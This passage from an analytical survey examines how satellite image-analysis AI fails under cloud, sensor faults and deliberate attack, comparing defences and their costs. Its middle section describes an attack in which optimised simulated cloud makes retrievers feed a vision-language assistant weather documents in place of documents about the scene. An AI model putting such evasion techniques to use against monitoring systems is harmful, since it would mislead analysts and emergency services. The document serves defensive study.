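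In *RemoteShield*, Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to prefer answers that stay correct across clean and degraded versions of the same task. The degraded versions had cloudy images and carelessly worded questions. The model's accuracy in naming scenes fell from 75.1% on clean inputs to 70.7% on degraded ones, while GeoChat's fell from 65.4% to 39.3%. In answering questions about images, RemoteShield fell from 89.5% to 86.7%, while EarthDial started higher, at 92.8%, but fell to 80.0%. The same procedure generated the degraded inputs for training and testing, so these results may not carry over to real cloud.

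In *RSPDBench*, Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026) instead measured the effect of faults in the sensor or in later processing. They based the severity of each fault on the specifications of Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8, and tested nine models on five data sets. At the most severe level, blurring and coarser pixels lowered scores by 33% on average, noise by 10%, a brightness error by 5% and misaligned bands by 2%.

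No model was robust to everything. On one data set, lowering the resolution reduced DINOv3-Sat's score by 81% and RAMEN's by 16%, while an error in brightness calibration reduced DINOv3-Sat's by 0.5% and RAMEN's by 17.5%. A buyer who compared the two only on lower-resolution images would choose RAMEN, the model more sensitive to calibration errors.

Retraining the last stage of the models on degraded images helped when the fault left most of the information intact. On one data set, the average loss from noise fell from 15.6% to 3.7%. The loss from lower resolution fell from 52.1% but was still 19.7%, because retraining cannot restore detail that the image no longer contains.

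SHRUG-FM measures a third property, whether a system can recognise the images it is likely to get wrong. All three properties are useful to an operator because cloud and sensor faults are much more common than attacks, but none of the three studies included an attacker.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Threat covered | Strongest test passed | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Small changes to pixel values | White-box attack on MSTAR radar images, with 75–84% still correct | Slower training and sometimes a larger network | Simulated reflectors; only 28% correct on Houston under AutoAttack |
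| Background masking and random patches (ARMOR for cars) | Patches on car roofs | Digital patch designed against the defence, with average confidence of 0.62 | Little beyond ordinary training | Confidence of 0.48 under the best attack, and 0.65 on blurred images without a patch |
| JPEG compression or added noise | Fine changes to pixel values | Only attacks that did not allow for it | Very low | 8–12% accuracy on web pages once the attacker knew |
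| Diffusion purification (UAD-RS) | Pixel changes of unknown type | Only attacks that ignored the purifier | Many rounds of noise removal per image | A similar purifier for photographs fell from 70.6% to 16.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | Any change within the certified radius | Mathematical proof, for colour photographs and medical images | Often 1,000 or more runs per image | Patches; no known certificates for multispectral or radar data |
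| Abstention (SHRUG-FM) | Unfamiliar scenes | Natural errors in burn-scar maps, cut from 33% to 9% by refusing half the images | Several models and people to check refusals | Similar confidence checks missed errors under heavy cloud |
| Training on degraded images (RemoteShield) | Cloud, fog and careless wording | Simulated degradation of the kind used in training | Extra training data | No test against an attacker; weather training barely helped a car detector against patches |

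## When does a perception error become a wrong action?

A wrong output does harm only when a machine or a person acts on it. The danger is greatest when the action follows within seconds, nobody checks the output first, and nobody can undo the result. An onboard filter that deletes images meets all three conditions. An assistant that answers an analyst's questions usually meets none of them, although its mistakes can be harder to recognise.

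| System | How soon it acts | Who checks first | Can anyone undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard filter that deletes cloudy images | Before the satellite sends its data | Nobody | No |
| Satellite that chooses its next target | Within 90 seconds | Nobody | Not on that pass, but a later one may show the same place |
| Automatic wildfire alert | Within minutes | Dispatchers or groups like Watch Duty, if anyone | A service can withdraw a false alert, but a missed fire keeps burning |
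| Assistant that retrieves documents | When someone acts on its answer | The reader | Usually |

*SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) cites PhiSat-1 as an example of a satellite using a neural network to filter out clouds and select what to send down. In digital tests, a pattern on the ground caused a copy of that filter to classify clear land as cloud. If a satellite deletes the images its filter rejects, such an error destroys the only copy, and people on the ground would see the same gap that a cloudy day would leave.

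If a satellite retrains its model on a falsified image, it may also misread later, genuine ones. According to *Learning in Orbit* (2026), the European satellite OPS-SAT was the first to retrain an onboard model on live data in flight.

### From flight tests to simulated fires

In July 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) began flight tests of a system called Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6, a commercial satellite. The satellite tilted forward 40 to 50 degrees to photograph the area about 500 km ahead. Onboard software found the clouds in the picture and chose where to point the camera for a clear view. The satellite then tilted back and photographed the ground as it passed over. NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) reports that this took less than 90 seconds, without human involvement. If the scene ahead is too cloudy, the satellite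 cancels the picture to save storage.

The team had flown eight tests by the end of August 2025. The first flights tested only cloud avoidance, and JPL left the search for storms, wildfires and volcanic eruptions to later tests. A mistake in avoiding clouds loses one picture, but a false fire detection could draw the camera away from a real fire, and the satellite would be past both before anyone on the ground knew.

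In the early tests, the camera's colour bands did not line up properly at such a steep angle, so the team switched to a classifier that needs only one band. This made the system more reliable, but it may also have made it easier to deceive, because using more bands was by far the best protection against painted patterns in the study of the PhiSat-1 filter. Nobody appears to have tested whether the switch had this effect.

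JPL's Federated Autonomous Measurement (FAME) project is also linking satellites so that one can direct another. Software can analyse an image, issue an alert and request further observations automatically, according to NASA JPL. Open Cosmos (2026), which operates two of the satellites, says the network will connect more than 50. Marc Boucher, who writes about the space industry, reports that JPL planned to have seven spacecraft by spring 2026 and 20 by late 2027, and hoped for 60 by mid-2028. One false detection could redirect several satellites, but their images might also expose the mistake if the software treats the first detection as unconfirmed.

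Pearl, Warner and Lee (2026), in *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites*, simulated a more ambitious system in which satellites would detect possible fires, select those that were probably real and change their orbits to watch them. The 14-day simulation used the locations of real wildfires and the orbits of two working weather satellites, but software generated all the images. These images had no clouds and showed each fire as a smooth blob of heat. On them, the team's preferred detector found 97% of the fires, and 96% of its detections were correct.

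Real images may be much harder for a model than simulated ones. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that was developed on simulated images and then run on a European satellite. The first real images differed significantly from the simulated ones, and the system had to be adapted after launch. The team concludes that simulation reduces risk before a flight, but only representative data from orbit can show how well a model works.

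Pearl and colleagues do build in a safeguard. A fire becomes a priority target only when the system's confidence exceeds 95%. The detector's confidence averaged 72% on the test images and never exceeded 82%, so one detection is not enough. With each new detection, the system updates its confidence from P to

cP ÷ (cP + f(1 − P)),

where c is the detector's confidence on the new pass and f stands for its rate of false detections, which the team sets at about 0.31. If the detector is 72% confident every time, the combined figure rises from 72% to 86%, then 93%, then 97%. The fourth detection therefore makes the fire a priority.

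This formula treats each pass as independent evidence, but the same model classifies every pass. A hot factory roof or a persistent forgery that causes one false detection will probably cause another. The system would then become 97% confident in a false fire just as quickly as in a real one. It might use fuel that the satellite cannot replace to watch the false one.

### An assistant that looks up documents

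Some assistants look for relevant documents, such as scene descriptions or disaster reports, before they answer a question about an image. A retriever converts the image into a list of numbers and finds the documents whose numbers match it best. A vision-language model then writes an answer based on the image and those documents. An attacker who alters the image may therefore change which documents the retriever finds as well as the answer.

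Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, tested this by adding simulated cloud and haze to 700 overhead images, aiming to make retrievers return documents about the weather instead of the scene. The attacker could use copies of the retrievers to prepare the images but could not alter the assistant or its documents. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one weather document appeared among the top five.

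| Retriever | Unaltered image | Cloud not optimised to mislead | Cloud optimised to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP | 0.7 | 16.4 | 43.3 |
| OpenAI CLIP, larger version | 0.9 | 22.1 | 39.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.4 | 11.3 | 19.9 |
| OpenAI CLIP, smaller version | 0.9 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| RemoteCLIP | 0.9 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

Unoptimised cloud had more than half the effect of optimised cloud for four of the five retrievers. Blurring the images also changed the top five documents retrieved more than 99% of the time, although it rarely brought up documents about weather.

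The team then tested whether the wrong documents affected the answers, using only the 303 images for which the attack on GeoRSCLIP had succeeded. Qwen2.5-VL, the most affected of six vision-language models, newly described weather in 172 of its answers, or 57%. LLaVA-1.5 did so in 28%. The team did not test answers for the other 397 images, so the Qwen2.5-VL total across all 700 is at least 172, or about 25%.

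The documents may not have caused all of these answers. The vision-language model also receives the altered image, which looks cloudy, so it might have mentioned haze even with the right documents. Pairing the altered images with the original documents would separate the two effects. An answer that mentions haze may also be harmless if it still describes the airport underneath. The result would be more worrying if an attacker could make the system retrieve a chosen false document, such as a report that a dam is intact, but the study did not test this.

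An analyst can usually check an assistant's answer before acting on it. But an answer with documents attached looks better supported than a label alone, so the analyst may check it less carefully. Some systems leave out the analyst. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) describes a Chinese system in which a language model plans the work and assigns it to other AI agents. An image of its display shows the software flagging ship activity in a port without human intervention.

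### How far do risk scores rest on judgement?

In *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, presented in February 2026 at the satellite security workshop SpaceSec, Shigol, Peled and colleagues tried to rank the dangers to AI on satellites. They adapted *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a general system for scoring attacks on AI. All three of FRAME's creators also worked on the satellite version.

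*FRAME* starts with a questionnaire for the system's owner. The owner rates from 0 to 1 how easily a particular attacker could meet each condition for an attack, such as being able to alter the training data. The software multiplies the ratings for each attack, so an attack with three conditions rated 0.5 starts with a feasibility of 0.125. It then rescales the results across all attacks. The owner also rates how much harm a wrong answer, a leak or a slowdown would cause.

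The third factor is the success rate of similar attacks in published experiments. If no experiment matches the system, *FRAME* relaxes the matching criteria and gives less weight to poorer matches. A satellite model's score may therefore rest partly on attacks against quite different systems.

For satellites, Shigol and colleagues added weights for how exposed a system is:

| Feature | Most exposed | Intermediate | Least exposed |
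|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the model | User equipment, 1.0 | Ground system, 0.7; satellite payload, 0.4 | Satellite's core systems, 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low, 1.0 | Medium, 0.8 | Geostationary, 0.7 |
| Operator | Private or research body, 0.8 | Commercial company, 0.5 | Government, 0.2 |

*FRAME* describes its location weights as "heuristic indicators", not measured probabilities. If the weights multiply like its other ratings, a model in the payload of a research satellite in low orbit gets 0.4 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.32, while the same model on a government's geostationary satellite gets 0.056. No data on attacks support this almost sixfold difference.

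The team scored five uses of AI, none of which involves images of the Earth. Steering a communications satellite's beams had the highest average risk, at 9.03 for its most threatened security goal. Next came allocating radio frequencies at 8.93, detecting unusual radio traffic at 8.41, monitoring a satellite's health at 7.23 and avoiding jamming at 6.97. The paper's abstract calls anti-jamming and fault detection "especially vulnerable", although these two uses scored lowest. The team also labels frequency allocation as ground-based in the results but places it on the satellite in the description. The location weight would be 0.7 in one case and 0.4 in the other.

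Shigol and colleagues defend their weights with a sensitivity test. When they changed the gaps between orbit weights, for example, the scores shifted but data poisoning and similar attacks still ranked highest. This supports the weights less than it appears to, because every attack on a given satellite presumably gets the same orbit weight, so changing it should not reorder those attacks. A better test would be to have several experts fill in the questionnaire separately and compare their rankings. The team recommends expert surveys as future work.

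They also argue that manipulation is "not a theoretical threat" because poisoning and evasion often appear among the top threats, but that frequency comes from the scoring method, not from a record of attacks. An owner can use the scores to decide what to examine first, but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

*An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (Jingjie He, 2025) examines the subject in arms control, where analysts use satellite images to monitor nuclear sites. The conference abstract names four threats: poisoning, evasion, inferring a model's data and extracting the model. He wrote about the subject again in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 2026. Image analysis is central to this work. Shigol and colleagues discuss its weaknesses, including camouflage and false fire detections, but do not give it a risk score.

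The arms-control setting also shows that scoring threats separately can miss how one makes another easier. Shigol and colleagues treat model extraction as a privacy problem and rank privacy below integrity. But a government that copied an inspector's model would have something close to white-box access, and could test its camouflage against the copy until the copy no longer detected a hidden building.

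He's abstract proposes six kinds of defence, including quality control of data and models, better monitoring, training for people and contingency plans. Most would still be useful if the likelihood estimates were wrong.

### Has anyone attacked a working model?

There is no widely known, confirmed attack on an Earth-observation model in operational use, although an incident database or an obscure report may contain one. The documented attacks hit other parts of the system. Hackers disrupted the satellite company Viasat, and jammers have interfered with satellite broadcasts and GPS. Shigol and colleagues cite experiments for attacks on models that analyse images, and the false fires they mention come from the study by Salkield and colleagues. Mahendran and colleagues also found no observed attack on a working weather-forecast system.

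Real-world attacks are also poorly documented in other fields. Raff, Benaroch and Farris note in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that a survey of attacks on recommendation software documented no practical case outside the laboratory. A survey of data poisoning identified no real examples either. But attacks on a commercial phishing detector show that models in everyday use can be vulnerable.

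A lack of reported attacks is evidence that attacks are rare only if somebody would have noticed them. Suppose an operator investigates 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and finds no attack. If the investigators would recognise every attack, they can be 95% confident that attacks cause fewer than 0.3% of outputs. If they would recognise only one in ten, the limit rises to 3%. If they are not looking for attacks at all, the result puts no limit on how common attacks are.

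Many organisations are probably close to that last case. Raff and colleagues cite research that found that most practitioners were unfamiliar with attacks on AI. In a 2020 study, only six of 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to make their models robust. A company that has never considered such an attack is likely to record it as an ordinary error.

Some attacks also leave more evidence than others. A false fire alert sends someone to an unburnt field, where they may ask what went wrong, but a hidden fire produces no alert to investigate, and people may later blame smoke, cloud or a gap in coverage. Armed forces have good reason to keep successful deceptions secret, whether they carried them out or fell for them. Reporting also depends on what people count as an attack on AI. Few people would report a decoy aircraft meant for human analysts as one, even if it also fooled a detector.

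The lack of known cases is reasonable evidence against frequent, damaging attacks on public services such as fire alerts, where many people would notice the results. It is much weaker evidence against rare or hidden attacks, and almost no evidence against attacks on military systems.

### When do two sensors help?

Two sensors are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two fire sensors reports a false fire in 1% of its images of places without a fire, and a service sends an alert only when both report one. If their errors are independent, this happens in

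0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of cases, or once in 10,000 pairs of images. If the errors have a correlation r, the rate for two sensors with the same error rate p is

p² + rp(1 − p).

With a correlation of only 0.1, the service would send about 11 false alerts per 10,000 pairs instead of one. With a correlation of 0.5 it would send about 50, and with a correlation of 1 it would send 100, the same as with a single sensor.

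An operator can estimate this correlation from past errors, but an attacker can change it. Two satellites that send data through the same antenna may have almost unrelated errors for years, but someone who takes control of the antenna can falsify the data from both at once. A bonfire would fool any number of heat sensors, because they would all measure the heat correctly. A separate antenna protects against falsified data from a hijacked antenna but not against the bonfire, so the operator has to choose the second source with a particular attack in mind.

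The rule for combining the sensors also affects how often errors lead to wrong actions. If each sensor independently misses 10% of real fires, a service that requires both to detect a fire will miss 19%, and an attacker can hide a fire by fooling only one. If either sensor can trigger an alert, the service misses only 1% of fires, but its false-alert rate rises to about 2%, and an attacker needs to forge only one detection. A sensible compromise is to take a closer look when one sensor detects a fire and send a crew only when both do.

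Taking a closer look takes time, but the delay shrinks as satellite coverage improves. The FireSat constellation is planned to have more than 50 satellites by 2030 and cover the whole planet every 20 minutes, according to the California Wildfire and Forest Resilience Task Force's *California Launches “FireSat” Wildfire-detection Satellites* (2026). However, satellites with the same design and software are likely to share many errors. A different kind of satellite with a separate data link would be a better check, even if its image arrived later or showed less detail.

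### Making mistakes easier to correct

Raff and colleagues argue that companies can often reduce the risk of attack more cheaply by redesigning the system around a model than by making the model robust. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one, assuming that every attack fools the first and none fools the second. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less accuracy than

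A × p,

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of cases, the limit is 0.95 percentage points.

Attacks on satellite images are probably much rarer. At a rate of one in 100,000, the limit falls to about 0.001 points, so almost any loss of accuracy would be too much. But if a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 0.9 points. Adversarial training lowered the six robust hyperspectral networks' accuracy on clean data by up to 1.7 points, so it might or might not be worthwhile even then. Real defences do not stop every attack, so the true limit is lower. The calculation also assumes a fixed attack rate, although attackers may try more often once they find a weakness.

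Keeping the raw data is among the least demanding alternatives. Suppose a satellite keeps a random 5% of the images that its cloud filter rejects. If a pattern on the ground makes the filter reject 60 clear images of one site, the satellite has a 95% chance of keeping at least one of them. If two-thirds of all images are cloudy, it would have to send down only about 10% more images. Someone would still have to look at them, and this sampling would probably miss an event that lasted a single day. Keeping a small, low-resolution copy of every rejected image would work better for such short events.

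Shigol and colleagues recommend keeping old versions of a model so that operators can reverse a bad update, which is especially important if the satellite trains the model in orbit. They also suggest comparing onboard results with those from the ground. This would expose tampering between the two, but if both computers run the same model on the same false image, they will produce the same wrong answer.

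They also recommend that a satellite fall back on fixed rules when its model behaves abnormally. For a system like Dynamic Targeting, the rule could be to photograph whatever lies directly below. That would waste some storage on clouds but would not lose the scene. Fallback rules are riskier when they stop a service altogether, because an attacker could trigger them on purpose.

Delaying an action gives people time to catch an error, but the harm caused by the delay depends on the action. A fire service can point a second satellite at a suspected fire immediately, since a false alarm would do little harm. It can also send dispatchers a message marked "unconfirmed". It should demand more evidence before it evacuates a town, although people could die if it waits too long and the fire is real. Deleting an image is rarely urgent, so a satellite with enough storage can wait until someone on the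 ground has seen a copy.

Human confirmation is not always possible. A satellite with 90 seconds to choose a target may have no contact with the ground during that time. When people do have time to check, they need information the model did not use. During the Morrill Fire, Watch Duty's staff could confirm the first satellite detection only with more satellite detections. A call to a nearby farm would have been a more independent check, if anyone lived close enough to see the smoke.
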